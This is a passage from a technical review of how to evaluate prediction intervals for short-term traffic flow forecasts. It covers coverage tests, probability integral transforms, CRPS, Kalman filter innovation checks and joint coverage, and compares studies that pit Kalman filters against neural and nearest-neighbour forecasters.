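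LR_ind = −2 log [ (1 − π)^(n₀₀+n₁₀) π^(n₀₁+n₁₁) / ((1 − π₀)^n₀₀ π₀^n₀₁ (1 − π₁)^n₁₀ π₁^n₁₁) ],

where π₀ and π₁ are the miss rates after a hit and after a miss. Suppose that six of the 15 misses in 300 forecasts directly followed another miss, so that π₁ is 40% and π₀ is 3.2%. Kupiec's statistic is zero, because the overall rate is perfect, but LR_ind is 19, far above 3.84. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test, with a threshold of 5.99.

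These tests often fail to detect a bad model. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated returns whose variance followed a GARCH process and tested several models on samples of 250 days. One model used a constant variance equal to the true average, much as a Kalman filter might use fixed noise variances. The joint test rejected it in only 25% of samples. Each sample had just 2.5 expected misses, so a traffic forecaster with 5% misses and months of data has a much better chance of detecting a bad model.

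A weakness of Christoffersen's test that matters more for traffic is that it compares only neighbouring forecasts, so an interval that misses at 8:00 every morning and at no other time passes easily. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found this approach inappropriate when the variance follows a regular cycle, as it does within a trading day, and used a regression instead. The dynamic quantile test, described in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017), similarly regresses misses on earlier misses and on the forecasts themselves. For traffic, the hour and the day of the week are obvious variables to add. If any of these variables helps to predict a miss, the intervals leave out information that was known in advance.

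Overlapping forecasts need separate treatment because their misses can cluster even when the model is correct. An hour-ahead forecast issued every 15 minutes shares three quarters of its hour with the next one. In the local-level example, the correct filter's successive hour-ahead errors have a correlation of 0.43. Testing every fourth forecast avoids the overlap but needs a long record. In *Real-time VaR Calculations for Crypto Derivatives in kdb+/q* (2023), separating 413 overlapping estimates in a similar way would have left several groups with no misses, which made a regression test impossible.

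### Coverage at rush hour

Overall coverage is exactly 95% if intervals cover 80% of flows during rush hour, which makes up a fifth of the day, and 98.75% during the quieter remainder. One can detect this difference by computing coverage separately for each kind of case. Several groupings are useful for traffic because each points to a different fault.

| Grouping | What a coverage gap suggests |
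|---|---|
| Hour and type of day | The variance doesn't follow the daily cycle |
| Forecast flow | The noise grows with the flow, but the interval doesn't |
| Incidents and roadworks already logged | The forecaster lacks an input or reacts too slowly |
| Detector | A site is faulty or unlike the others |
| Horizon | In a Kalman filter, the ratio of Q to R may be wrong |

*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies this grouping by hour to electricity generation. The standard methods had poor coverage in the early morning and evening. The proposed method widened the intervals at those times and narrowed them around midday, and its coverage stayed close to the target at all hours.

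Checking coverage in small groups produces false alarms. Thirty days of 15-minute data give 120 forecasts for each hour of the day, so each hour's measured coverage has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Even if the intervals have the correct 95% coverage at every hour, there is a 71% chance that measured coverage for at least one of the 24 hours falls outside its normal range. The average gap between an hour's measured coverage and 95% would be about 1.6 points, and the worst hour would typically show about 91%. The worst-district figure in *CONTINA* is biased in the same direction, so it should be compared with what a calibrated forecaster would get on the same number of observations.

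Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, avoid choosing the groups in advance. They train a classifier to predict whether an interval will contain the outcome, using whatever was known when the interval was issued. If coverage is 95% in every situation, the best possible prediction is a constant 0.95. They therefore compare the classifier with that constant on data it wasn't trained on:

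average of (0.95 − Z)² − (h − Z)²,

where Z is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and h is the classifier's predicted probability of a hit. In the rush-hour example, a perfect classifier would score 0.0056. The square root of this, 7.5 percentage points, is the typical distance between actual and stated coverage. A weaker classifier finds less, so a clearly positive result shows that coverage varies, while a result near zero doesn't prove that it is constant. With traffic, the training and test data should consist of different days, since neighbouring quarter-hours are too alike to count as new data.

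Groups should depend only on what was known at the time of the forecast. In the earlier example, where a road has a 5% chance of a crash, a perfect 95% interval can contain every flow when there is no crash and none when there is one. If we then group the forecasts by whether a crash happened, coverage is 100% in the group without crashes and 0% in the group with them, although the forecaster made no mistake.

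In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose forecasting models, without training them on local data, on speeds at congestion-prone detectors in California. The 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage when traffic flowed freely throughout the forecast period. When traffic was neither free-flowing throughout nor fully congested throughout, coverage an hour ahead fell as low as 54.9%. But they classified the periods by the observed speeds, so some of this drop would appear even with perfectly calibrated forecasts.

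Some of the shortfall in coverage is a real fault in the models, which typically put one range between the free-flow and congested speeds, where traffic rarely stays. Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage only from 54.9% to 56.1%. Replacing some of the model's samples with past speeds from the same detector raised it to 71.2%, because the samples could then include both free-flow and congested speeds. This also widened the intervals, by roughly 50 to 80% according to Wang and colleagues.

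### Checking the whole distribution

Checking the coverage of a 95% interval tests only one range of a forecast distribution, while the probability integral transform tests the whole distribution. For each observed flow y, the transform is u = F(y), the forecast probability of a flow no higher than y. If the distributions are right, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of its values should be flat. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) brought this check to finance, where successive values of u should also be independent.

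The histogram's shape shows what is wrong with the forecast. If the stated standard deviation is 20% too small, the lowest and highest tenths each contain about 15% of the values, which gives a U shape. If the standard deviation is too large, the values cluster in the middle. If the forecasts are consistently too low, the values shift towards 1. In the crash example, a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance has exactly 95% coverage, but about 90% of the values of u lie between 0.37 and 0.78.

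Bar heights also vary by chance. With 300 flows and ten bars, each bar should contain about 30 values, and anything from about 20 to 40 is normal. Chandra and colleagues summarize their histogram with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of u and that of a uniform variable. They report 0.023, compared with 0.087 for a competing method. With fewer than about 3,500 independent values, 0.023 is too small to distinguish from perfect calibration. They computed the statistic before conformal correction, so it describes the network's original distribution, not the final intervals.

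When only a few vehicles are expected, the histogram is uneven even for a perfect forecast, because F jumps at each whole number. Drawing u at random between F(y − 1) and F(y) corrects this.

A flat histogram can still hide opposite errors that cancel, such as intervals too wide at night and too narrow at the peak. It also doesn't reward sharpness. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers both calibration and sharpness:

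CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed flow is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

σ [ω(2Φ(ω) − 1) + 2φ(ω) − 1/√π], with ω = (y − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, print this with the sign reversed in their preprint, so a program copied from it would prefer the worst forecasts.) When the settled filter forecasts 1,200 vehicles per hour and 1,400 arrive, the score is 152. When exactly 1,200 arrive, it is 20. For a point forecast the CRPS is simply the absolute error, here 200 and 0, so it can compare forecasters with and without a stated uncertainty.

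Pinball loss, which can train a network to output quantiles, can also score a forecast one quantile at a time. Averaging it over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the CRPS.

The CRPS, pinball loss and the interval score are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster can't improve her expected score by stating something other than what she believes. For the CRPS, consider a single threshold z. If the true probability of a flow at or below z is G and she states F, the expected squared difference is

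G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = (F − G)² + G(1 − G).

The first term is smallest when F = G. The second doesn't depend on her statement, and only better information about the traffic can reduce it. The same holds at every threshold, so she does best by stating the true distribution.

Proper scores still differ in how heavily they penalize the same fault. The following table uses the local-level filter, whose errors have a standard deviation of 87 vehicles per hour. Both noise variances are too small by a factor of ten in the first row and too large by the same factor in the last.

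| Stated standard deviation | 95% interval | Coverage | Average CRPS | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | ±54 | 46% | 57 | 1,239 |
| 87 | ±170 | 95% | 49 | 405 |
| 274 | ±537 | 100% | 75 | 1,073 |

The narrow interval misses more than half the flows, but its CRPS is only 17% worse than the correct interval's, while its interval score is three times as high. An agency concerned with bounds that flows rarely exceed should therefore use the interval score or the pinball loss at those bounds. A small improvement in CRPS may come entirely from better point forecasts.

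### Checks on a filter's innovations

A Kalman filter states the variance S of each innovation e in advance, which allows two more checks. First, successive innovations should be uncorrelated, because any pattern in them would help to forecast the next flow. With n innovations, an estimated correlation normally lies within ±1.96/√n of zero, or ±0.11 for 300. The filter whose gain was 0.7 instead of 0.346 had a correlation of −0.27, which a sample of 300 would reveal clearly even though its one-step intervals were correct. To test the first m lags together, the Ljung–Box statistic is

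n(n + 2) Σ r_k²/(n − k), for k = 1 to m,

where r_k is the correlation between innovations k steps apart. Its threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. For 15-minute data, lags of 96 and 672 should also be examined, because a correlation there means that a daily or weekly pattern remains.

Second, the average of e²/S should be 1. If the innovations are independent and normal, the average has a standard error of √(2/n), so with 300 innovations it should be between about 0.84 and 1.16. For the filter with variances ten times too small, the average would be 10. This check is closely related to coverage, since e²/S is below 3.84 exactly when the flow is inside the 95% interval. But the average also uses the size of each error, so it needs less data to detect a wrong variance when the errors are normal.

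It is also more sensitive to outliers. If a detector falsely reports zero when the forecast was 1,200, e²/S is 192, which raises the average of 300 values by 0.64. The median is a useful second figure and should be about 0.45 for normal errors. If an adaptive filter sets S to the average of the last 20 squared innovations, the expected average is 1.11, not 1, because underestimating the variance raises the ratio more than overestimating it lowers the ratio.

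As with coverage, errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the earlier example with error standard deviations of 30 at night and 160 at the peak, a constant S equal to the average variance gives ratios of 0.07 and 1.93, which average to 1. Computing the ratio by hour would show the problem, as would checking whether large values of e²/S tend to follow one another.

### Covering several flows at once

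Someone planning a one-hour lane closure may need all twelve five-minute flows to stay within their intervals. If the errors are independent, twelve 95% intervals all contain their flows only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). If the errors are perfectly correlated, the figure is 95%. It is at least 40% under any form of dependence, because the chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the twelve 5% chances, which is 60%.

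The same applies across detectors. *Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of intervals for n series. Those based only on shocks common to all series can keep the nominal level jointly, while those based only on each series' own shocks have joint coverage of about (1 − α)ⁿ. PEMS04 has 307 detectors. If their errors were independent, all 307 of their 95% intervals would contain the observed flows about once in seven million forecasts, or once in 65 years with a forecast every five minutes. Real errors are correlated, so this would happen more often, but joint coverage would still be far below 95%.

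One remedy is to divide α by the number of intervals. For twelve normal forecasts, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.87, which makes every interval 46% wider and guarantees joint coverage of at least 95% however the errors depend on one another. A less conservative method takes the largest of the twelve scaled errors, |e|/√S, from each past hour and uses the 95% quantile of these maxima as the multiplier. This method accounts for the actual correlation between errors but needs many past hours under similar conditions.

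Long and colleagues tested whether better joint coverage leads to better decisions. For each of 150 origin-destination pairs in Beijing and in Chengdu, they compared three routes. A forecaster gave each route an upper bound that its travel time should exceed only 10% of the time. A second version raised each bound by a multiple of the route's spread, using a multiple fitted on earlier days so that all three bounds would hold at once 90% of the time. The traveller always took the route with the lowest bound.

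| City and forecaster | Joint coverage, original | Joint coverage, adjusted | Change in late trips (points) | Change in average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, M1 | 83.2% | 92.3% | +0.16 | +0.6 s |
| Chengdu, M1 | 75.1% | 88.3% | +0.78 | +3.1 s |
| Chengdu, M2 | 74.0% | 90.6% | +0.92 | +4.4 s |

Coverage improved in all three comparisons, but slightly more trips were late. The adjustment changes which route has the lowest bound. Suppose route A has a bound of 24 minutes and a spread of 3, and route B has a bound of 25 and a spread of 1. Adding the spread once gives 27 and 26, so the traveller switches to B even if A is usually faster. When Long and colleagues added the same amount to every route, the ranking and the results didn't change.

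This is a fault of the decision rule more than of calibration. Choosing the lowest upper bound doesn't necessarily minimize the chance of being late, which also depends on how much time the traveller has. In Chengdu, with forecaster M2, choosing the lowest average forecast time made 16.8% of trips late, compared with 17.5% for the original bounds and 18.4% for the adjusted ones. The study uses hypothetical travellers and travel times calculated from processed speeds, not flows. Still, its results are a good reason to test an interval in the decision it is meant for, as well as to count its misses.

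### Ways to get a misleading result

Quiet hours dominate the average ratio of interval width to flow because their flows are small. If night intervals with a ratio of 2 and peak intervals with a ratio of 0.2 are equally common, narrowing the night intervals by 20% lowers the average ratio by 18%, while narrowing the peak intervals by 20% lowers it by only 2%. If no vehicles pass, the ratio is infinite. Dividing the average width by the average flow avoids both problems.

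Chandra and colleagues also report "coverage efficiency", which, judging from their figures, is coverage divided by relative width (91.4% / 0.43 = 2.13). A forecaster can raise this score by making intervals too narrow. With normal errors, an interval that contains only 50% of flows scores 35% higher than one that contains 90%, even if both are labelled "90%".

If a program replaces missing flows with its own forecasts, the filled-in values always fall inside their intervals and inflate the measured coverage. With 13.7% of the data missing, as on Interstate 75, intervals that cover 90% of real flows would appear to cover 91.4%. Filled-in values distort conformal calibration more, because each one adds an error of zero. If they make up half the calibration data, a nominal 95% interval covers only about 90% of real flows. Evaluations should leave these values out, but this isn't always possible.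 Long and colleagues, for example, used speeds that had already been smoothed and filled in, with no record of which values were missing.

**Tuning on the test data.** A method with true coverage of 93% has about a 10% chance of reaching 95% or more on 300 forecasts. If someone tries ten such variants with independent misses, the chance that the best one reaches 95% is about two in three. Misses are less independent when the variants are tested on the same days, but reporting the best result still tends to overstate coverage. Wang and colleagues chose the share of replaced samples using ten held-out forecast windows and tested on the rest, and they acknowledge that a proper validation set would be better. Their results hardly changed over a wide range of shares, so the choice probably did little harm.

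Test data should also come after the training and calibration data, preferably with a gap. Chandra and colleagues left a gap of six hours, but a whole day would be safer, since traffic can stay abnormal for much of a day after a major incident.

Authors can make recalibration look successful by choosing which metric to report. Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets, none chosen for traffic in particular, using ensembles of five neural networks. On the 16 real datasets, proper scores largely agreed with each other, as did metrics based on counting coverage at several levels. The correlation between the two groups' rankings ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative, so some metrics partly reversed the order that others gave. When they applied four recalibration methods, at least one metric improved while another got worse for nearly every dataset and method.

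They then introduced deliberate faults into artificial forecasts and recorded which metrics changed by at least 3%. Proper scores generally changed by less than this when the standard deviations were 10% too small. For normal errors, that fault worsens the CRPS by only 0.3% and the interval score of a 95% interval by 2.2%. The correct forecast still scores better on average, but detecting such a small difference takes a large sample.

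Their two recommended metrics have serious weaknesses for traffic. The coverage width-based criterion equals the relative width if coverage reaches the nominal level, and otherwise multiplies that width by 1 + e^(50 × shortfall). At a nominal level of 95%, a drop in coverage from 95.0% to 94.9% therefore roughly doubles the criterion, although sampling error often exceeds 0.1 points. Intervals of zero width get a perfect score of zero.

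The other, the expected normalized calibration error, groups forecasts by their stated standard deviation and compares that deviation with the typical actual error in each group. This is a good test of a variance that changes, but a filter with a constant variance has only one group, so its calibration error would be zero in the night and peak example. Grouping the same forecasts by hour would show that typical errors were 26% of the stated standard deviation at night and 139% at the peak.

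## Which approach has done better when tested on the same data?

Only a few studies have tested intervals from a Kalman filter and a learned forecaster on the same traffic data. The most direct comparison, from 2017, used 300 hourly observations from one border crossing, and neither approach clearly did better. Each later study lacks something a fair test would need.

### Three methods at a border crossing

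Lin, Handley and Sadek (2017), in *Interval Prediction of Short-Term Traffic Volume Based on Extreme Learning Machine*, forecast the number of cars entering the United States from Canada over the Peace Bridge. They used hourly counts between 7:00 and 21:00 from 1 January to 1 March 2014, training on the first 600 and testing on the last 300, which covered 20 days.

Their learned forecaster, PSO-ELM, is a small neural network with 20 hidden units and two outputs, the lower and upper bounds. An extreme learning machine (ELM) sets the weights into the hidden units at random and keeps them fixed, so only the 40 weights leading to the outputs need fitting. Particle swarm optimization (PSO) then adjusts these 40 weights to minimize the sum of coverage error and a measure of interval width. It runs for 150 rounds with 50 candidate sets of weights, moving each towards the best set found so far.

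The two comparison methods were a Kalman filter, built with the R package *dlm*, and an autoregressive moving average (ARMA) model. The table gives each method's coverage on the test data, with the mean interval width in vehicles per hour in brackets.

| Nominal level | PSO-ELM | Kalman filter | ARMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.3% (256) | 87.0% (205) | 84.0% (375) |
| 95% | 95.0% (295) | 93.0% (244) | 89.0% (447) |
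| 99% | 99.3% (397) | 97.3% (320) | 95.0% (587) |

Lin and colleagues point out that only the network reached the nominal level every time. But with 300 forecasts, the filter's shortfalls at 90% and 95% are 1.7 and 1.6 standard errors, so a calibrated filter could easily have produced either. Chance is a less likely explanation at 99%, where the filter missed 8 observations. A calibrated forecaster would miss 3 on average and 8 or more only about 1% of the time.

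Heavy-tailed errors could explain this result, although 8 misses are too few to be sure. The filter's three interval widths are in the ratio 1.645 to 1.96 to 2.576, which are the multipliers of a normal distribution, and its stated standard deviation averages 62 vehicles per hour. If the errors were normal but slightly larger than stated, widening the intervals by the same percentage would correct all three levels. Instead, the intervals needed to be about 8 or 9% wider at 90% and 95%, but 16% wider at 99%.

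ARMA's intervals were 1.8 times as wide as the filter's, yet too many observations fell outside them at every confidence level. This is odd, because an ARMA model that receives each new observation can be written as a Kalman filter. Either the software selected a poor model, or the model forecast many hours ahead without updates. The result is therefore weak evidence about ARMA models in general.

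### Was the network better calibrated?

The network's coverage is almost too close to perfect. Its 90%, 95% and 99% intervals missed 29, 15 and 2 observations, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss 30, 15 and 3 on average. Even such a forecaster would come within one miss of the average at both 90% and 95% in less than a quarter of such tests. The 95% intervals also had zero coverage error in the test, although their error fell only to 3.7 percentage points while the swarm was optimizing them.

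Luck or tuning may explain this. The measure of width contains two weights, which Lin and colleagues "tuned carefully" for each nominal level. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so it is unclear which data they used to choose the weights. If they used any of the test data, the reported coverage is too favourable. The filter had no comparable adjustment for each level.

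The filter does better than the network if its intervals are relabelled by the coverage they achieved. Its 95% intervals covered 93% of the observations with a mean width of 244, while the network's 90% intervals covered 90.3% with a mean width of 256. An agency that wanted 90% coverage could therefore have used the filter's 95% intervals and had both fewer misses and narrower intervals on average. For 95% coverage, interpolating between the filter's results gives a mean width of roughly 270, compared with the network's 295. This relabelling uses hindsight, but conformal prediction could have made a similar correction from the filter's errors on held-out data.

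The interval score would show which method did better. For the network, it can be calculated using the average distance by which observations missed the bounds, and it is 321 at the 90% level, 372 at 95% and 454 at 99%. Lin and colleagues don't give these distances for the filter. The filter would have the better score if its misses averaged less than about 45 vehicles per hour at 90% and 95%, and less than 25 at 99%. If its errors were nearly normal, its misses would average under 30 at 90% and 95%, so it probably scored better at those levels. At 99%, either method could have scored better.

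Lin and colleagues also consider the network's result promising because its weights stayed fixed during the test, while the filter updated every hour. This handicap is smaller than it sounds, because the network took recent volumes as inputs and so also responded to each new observation. Nothing in the description suggests that the filter re-estimated its noise variances, so the study doesn't test the adaptive filter with SARIMA and GARCH that Guo, Huang and Williams had proposed three years earlier.

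### Misses that a calendar could have predicted

Lin and colleagues are among the few who checked when observations fell outside the network's prediction intervals. At the 90% level, 16 observations were above the upper bound, and 13 of these fell on Presidents' Day or between Friday and Sunday. Those days made up 135 of the 300 test hours. Traffic exceeded the upper bound in 9.6% of those hours and 1.8% of the others, compared with an intended 5%. Of the 13 observations below the lower bound, 10 came on ordinary weekdays, mostly in the afternoon peak.

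The network received no calendar information. Each day in the dataset has 15 hours, so if the network's 14 input units held the last 14 hourly volumes, they stopped one hour short of the same hour on the previous day. Two home games of the Buffalo Sabres ice hockey team also affected traffic. On 26 February, traffic was above the upper bound at 16:00, as Canadian fans drove to the game, and below the lower bound at 19:00 and 20:00, while they were watching it.

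The training objective didn't discourage such clusters. Its width measure includes a penalty for how far each miss falls outside the interval, but relative to width, this penalty is only 1/120 as large at the 90% level as the one in the interval score. So only the coverage error kept the intervals wide enough, and that error doesn't depend on when the misses occur. Whether the filter's misses followed the same pattern is unknown.

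### The wrong formula on English motorways

The second comparison has far more data. In 2019, Liu and colleagues used 2002 flows from one station on the M25 and two on the M1, aggregated at 11 interval lengths from 3 to 30 minutes. They compared SARIMA and GARCH with nearest neighbours, a method that searches past data for the situations most like the present one and averages the flows that followed. Nearest neighbours belongs with the learned forecasters because it fits no noise model, though it has no network to train.

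Prediction intervals with a nominal level of 95% should miss 5% of the flows. Those from nearest neighbours missed about 5%, while those from GARCH missed 2% on the M1 and 2.5% on the M25. Liu and colleagues conclude that nearest neighbours did better on coverage and GARCH did better on width, and they call the overall result mixed.

The GARCH intervals missed fewer flows than the nearest-neighbour intervals and were also much narrower, with a width-to-flow ratio of around 0.8 compared with 2 to 3.5. Their kickoff percentage, the share of flows falling outside the intervals, was 2% rather than the intended 5%. Three months of 15-minute data give nearly 9,000 forecasts, so this is a real calibration error, but it is easy to correct. If the errors are normal, narrowing the intervals by 13 to 16% would raise the kickoff percentage to 5% and increase GARCH's advantage in width.

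The nearest-neighbour intervals were so wide because of their formula, which is the one for a confidence interval:

mean ± t × s/√n,

where n is the number of neighbours, s is the standard deviation of their flows and t is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution. If the next flow comes from the same normal distribution as the neighbours' flows, the share of misses can be calculated. The incorrect formula should miss about 9% of flows with 2 neighbours, 51% with 10 and 78% with 50. The reported rise from about 5% to 75%, steepest up to 10 neighbours, is close enough to leave little doubt about the cause.

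They responded by using only two neighbours for the intervals, though 10 to 40 gave the best point forecasts when they took a plain average. With two neighbours, t is 12.7, which happens to compensate for most of the error in the formula. The interval then extends 6.35 times the difference between the two flows on either side of their mean, but two flows provide very little information about how uncertain the traffic is. If the neighbours recorded 1,190 and 1,210 vehicles per hour, the interval is ±127. It is ±13 if they recorded 1,199 and 1,201, and ±1,270 if they recorded 1,100 and 1,300.

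With 20 neighbours and the correct formula, the nearest-neighbour intervals would be about 70% narrower on average, provided the neighbours' flows were no more spread out. The width-to-flow ratio would be between about 0.6 and 1, similar to GARCH's. So GARCH clearly did better in the test as it was run, but a correctly calculated nearest-neighbour interval might have done as well. It would still have needed more history, since the nearest-neighbour method searched up to nine months of past data, while SARIMA and GARCH started from a single week.

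### Newer rivals to the filter

Li, Guo and Zhong (2024), in *Real-Time Traffic Flow Uncertainty Quantification Based on Nonparametric Probability Density Function Estimation*, tested an online GARCH filter on 36 flow series from Britain and three American states. Their own method does not assume a normal distribution. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at each past value and adds the bumps to get the whole distribution, even if it is lopsided or heavy-tailed. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of this distribution give a 95% interval.

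They report that it outperformed the GARCH filter and three neural networks trained to output lower and upper bounds directly. This fits the evidence from the Peace Bridge, where the filter's normal multipliers seemed to fail furthest from the mean. Because a third method outperformed both the filter and the networks, the result doesn't show how those two rank against each other. The networks also learned their bounds from coverage and width, as PSO-ELM does, so a network with conformal correction might have done better.

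A more recent study, *Probabilistic Deep Learning for Traffic Density Prediction* (Lopes Gerum, Benton and Baykal-Gürsoy, 2025), tests stronger networks but no filter. It forecasts occupancy, a measure of how crowded a road is, on one motorway in Chicago and another in Milwaukee. Its linear model, ARMAX, combines ARMA with the month, weekday and hour, and assumes normal errors of constant variance, so it resembles a non-adaptive filter. The learned methods are gradient boosting (a sum of many small decision trees), DeepAR (a network that outputs the parameters of a gamma distribution) and a quantile network. The quantile network outputs the lowest quantile and then a series of non-negative increments, so its quantiles never cross.

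The table shows the results for 15 minutes ahead. A lower CRPS is better.

| Method | Chicago: coverage at 80% / 95% | Chicago: CRPS | Milwaukee: coverage at 80% / 95% | Milwaukee: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMAX | 88.6% / 94.4% | 0.0347 | 81.8% / 90.7% | 0.0315 |
| Gradient boosting | 77.7% / 93.4% | 0.0283 | 77.5% / 94.7% | 0.0194 |
| DeepAR | 97.1% / 98.3% | 0.0176 | 90.6% / 92.9% | 0.0195 |
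| Quantile network | 73.4% / 85.2% | 0.0105 | 73.2% / 98.0% | 0.0138 |

The quantile network had by far the best CRPS but some of the worst coverage. In Chicago, its 95% intervals missed almost three times as many observations as they should have, while the linear model's were nearly right. Lopes Gerum and colleagues argue that coverage should only be used to check that the output is reasonable, and that the CRPS shows which model is best. They are right that the network's forecasts contain more information. But in Chicago, someone relying on the network's upper bound would have seen traffic exceed it more often than someone relying on the linear model's. The network's intervals needed to be corrected using held-out data, which the study didn't do.

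Gradient boosting came closest to nominal coverage overall, with an average error of about 1 percentage point across the eight combinations of city, horizon and nominal level. The quantile network's average error was about 6 percentage points.

Some scores are hard to explain. In Chicago, ARMAX did worse 15 minutes ahead than a baseline that uses the historical distribution for that weekday and hour (0.0347 against 0.0323). A linear model that uses the hour and the latest occupancy shouldn't do worse than that baseline, so this was probably a weak version of ARMAX. In Milwaukee, the quantile network's CRPS was lower 15 minutes ahead than 5 minutes ahead, although forecasts normally get worse further ahead. The gap between the linear model and the networks may therefore be smaller than it looks.

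### The test that is missing

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of prediction intervals from an adaptive Kalman filter and a calibrated deep forecaster on a standard benchmark. The usual benchmarks are METR-LA, PEMS-BAY (speeds in the San Francisco Bay Area) and the numbered PEMS datasets.

Studies of prediction intervals on these datasets compare learned methods with one another. Guo, Han and colleagues apply different conformal corrections to the same networks. *Double-Diffusion* (2025) compares two diffusion models with DeepAR and Monte Carlo dropout, and the diffusion models had the best CRPS on both PEMS04 and PEMS08. When a filter appears on these benchmarks, it is as a baseline for point accuracy. The effort required can hardly explain why filters are missing from the interval comparisons, since the data are public and a filter for a single detector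 takes a few dozen lines of code.

### What has happened to the filter's lead in point accuracy

Smaller errors in point forecasts usually allow narrower intervals with the same coverage. *Short-Term Traffic Flow Forecasting* (Lippi, Bertini and Frasconi, 2013) compared nine methods on 15-minute working-day flows from 16 stations around Los Angeles. SARIMA with a Kalman filter had the lowest average percentage error. Neural networks were consistently less accurate than support vector regression, a method that forecasts from a weighted comparison with selected past cases.

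The adaptive filter in this test kept the SARIMA coefficients in its state and re-estimated the process noise Q at every step. SARIMA with fixed coefficients was less accurate than both the filter and support vector regression. Adaptation may not explain the filter's whole advantage over fixed SARIMA, because the filter used a separate model for each weekday, while the fixed version used one for the whole week. Between 7:00 and 8:00, the busiest hour examined, the filter was no longer consistently the most accurate, and support vector regression did better at some stations.

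The networks of 2013 were small and worked on one station at a time. Graph networks, which combine data from hundreds of detectors, have since performed best on the benchmarks. In tests by Sabbaqi and colleagues of forecasts an hour ahead, the best graph network's error was 34% lower on METR-LA and 33% lower on PEMS-BAY than that of an ARIMA model fitted with a Kalman filter. However, that ARIMA model lacked the seasonal part of the method that won in 2013.

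Weak baselines are a general problem. In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate linear model to each detector, using its last twelve observations and the time of day, with different coefficients for each forecast horizon. These models use no graph or data from neighbouring detectors, yet they substantially narrowed the gap to the graph networks on METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and four PEMS flow datasets.

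Without data from other detectors, deep learning seems to have no advantage. *Deep Learning for Road Traffic Forecasting* (2020) compared methods at 40 locations in Madrid, California, New York and Seattle, giving each method only the last five measurements from the same place. After careful tuning, five deep networks did no better than ensembles of decision trees. For short horizons, repeating the latest value was almost as accurate as all of them. The study left out statistical models such as SARIMA, so it doesn't show how a Kalman filter would compare, but its results suggest that a network is unlikely to have a large advantage at a single detector.

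### Getting started with little data

A Kalman filter can start with less data than a learned forecaster. Liu and colleagues needed one week of data to start SARIMA and GARCH, and in the test by Lippi and colleagues, the SARIMA filter did not improve further with more than two months of training. Forecasts are still less accurate in the first weeks than later. If departures from the weekly average are independent from week to week and Θ is 0.85, as on the M25, a forecast from that average alone would have an error standard deviation 36% larger after one week of data than after a long record, and 11% larger after five weeks. SARIMA offsets some of this extra error by also carrying recent deviations forward.

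*Short Duration Traffic Flow Prediction Using Kalman Filtering* argues that even SARIMA needs too much data for many places, and recommends a simpler filter for those places. On a road with no history, the local-level filter is usable within about an hour, although it lags behind the morning peak.

Neural networks lose more accuracy when the record is short. When Sabbaqi and colleagues cut the data for training and validation to 5% of METR-LA, about six days, the accuracy of most neural networks dropped drastically. Their own hybrid of a neural network and a Kalman filter lost much less. A new detector on a road network that already has many is an easier case for neural networks, because a model trained on neighbouring detectors can produce a forecast on the first day. A filter that treats each detector separately has no data to use until the new detector's counts arrive.

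Old training data can also make forecasts less accurate. At one station in the 2013 study, the error of a plain historical average rose from 8.7% one month after the training period to 11.1% after five months. An adaptive filter adjusts to changes in traffic as it runs, while a network with fixed weights has to be retrained.

### Computing time

Running a filter takes little computation, but fitting one can take a lot of time and memory. In the 2013 test, the SARIMA filter took longer to train than any other method, and more than twice as long as the best support vector method. Its standard fitting algorithm stores about r⁴/8 numbers, where r is the length of the season plus one. For a week of five working days, r is 481, so the algorithm stores nearly 7 billion numbers. These need over 50 gigabytes of memory, and the computer had 16. Fitting a separate model with a daily season for each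 weekday reduces this to 11 million numbers, with comparable accuracy. The layered filters that maintain the weekly average by exponential smoothing avoid the problem because they never put a whole week into the state.

Training a graph network now takes about an hour. *Eliminating Propagation Delay* (2026) reports average training times between 0.91 and 1.25 hours on PEMS04, or at most 15 seconds per detector. Training usually requires a graphics processor, and a deep ensemble multiplies the training time by the number of networks. Published comparisons seldom include enough information to compare computing requirements fairly. *Deep Learning for Road Traffic Forecasting* found that almost none of the papers it reviewed reported training times or numbers of parameters.

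New counts arrive only every five or fifteen minutes, so the time needed to produce a forecast rarely matters for either approach. Diffusion models may be an exception because they need many steps. The shortened sampling procedure tested in *Double-Diffusion* made the results on traffic 7 to 20% worse.

### Using the neighbouring detectors

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 8 km in five minutes, so a detector that far upstream can register a surge one time step before it arrives. Graph networks use such information automatically, but it is less clear how much it improves forecasts. Martin and colleagues found that a detector's next flow or speed correlates more strongly with its own past values than with its neighbours'. After they controlled for the detector's own value at the same lag, the correlation with its neighbours was fairly small but persisted over many lags.

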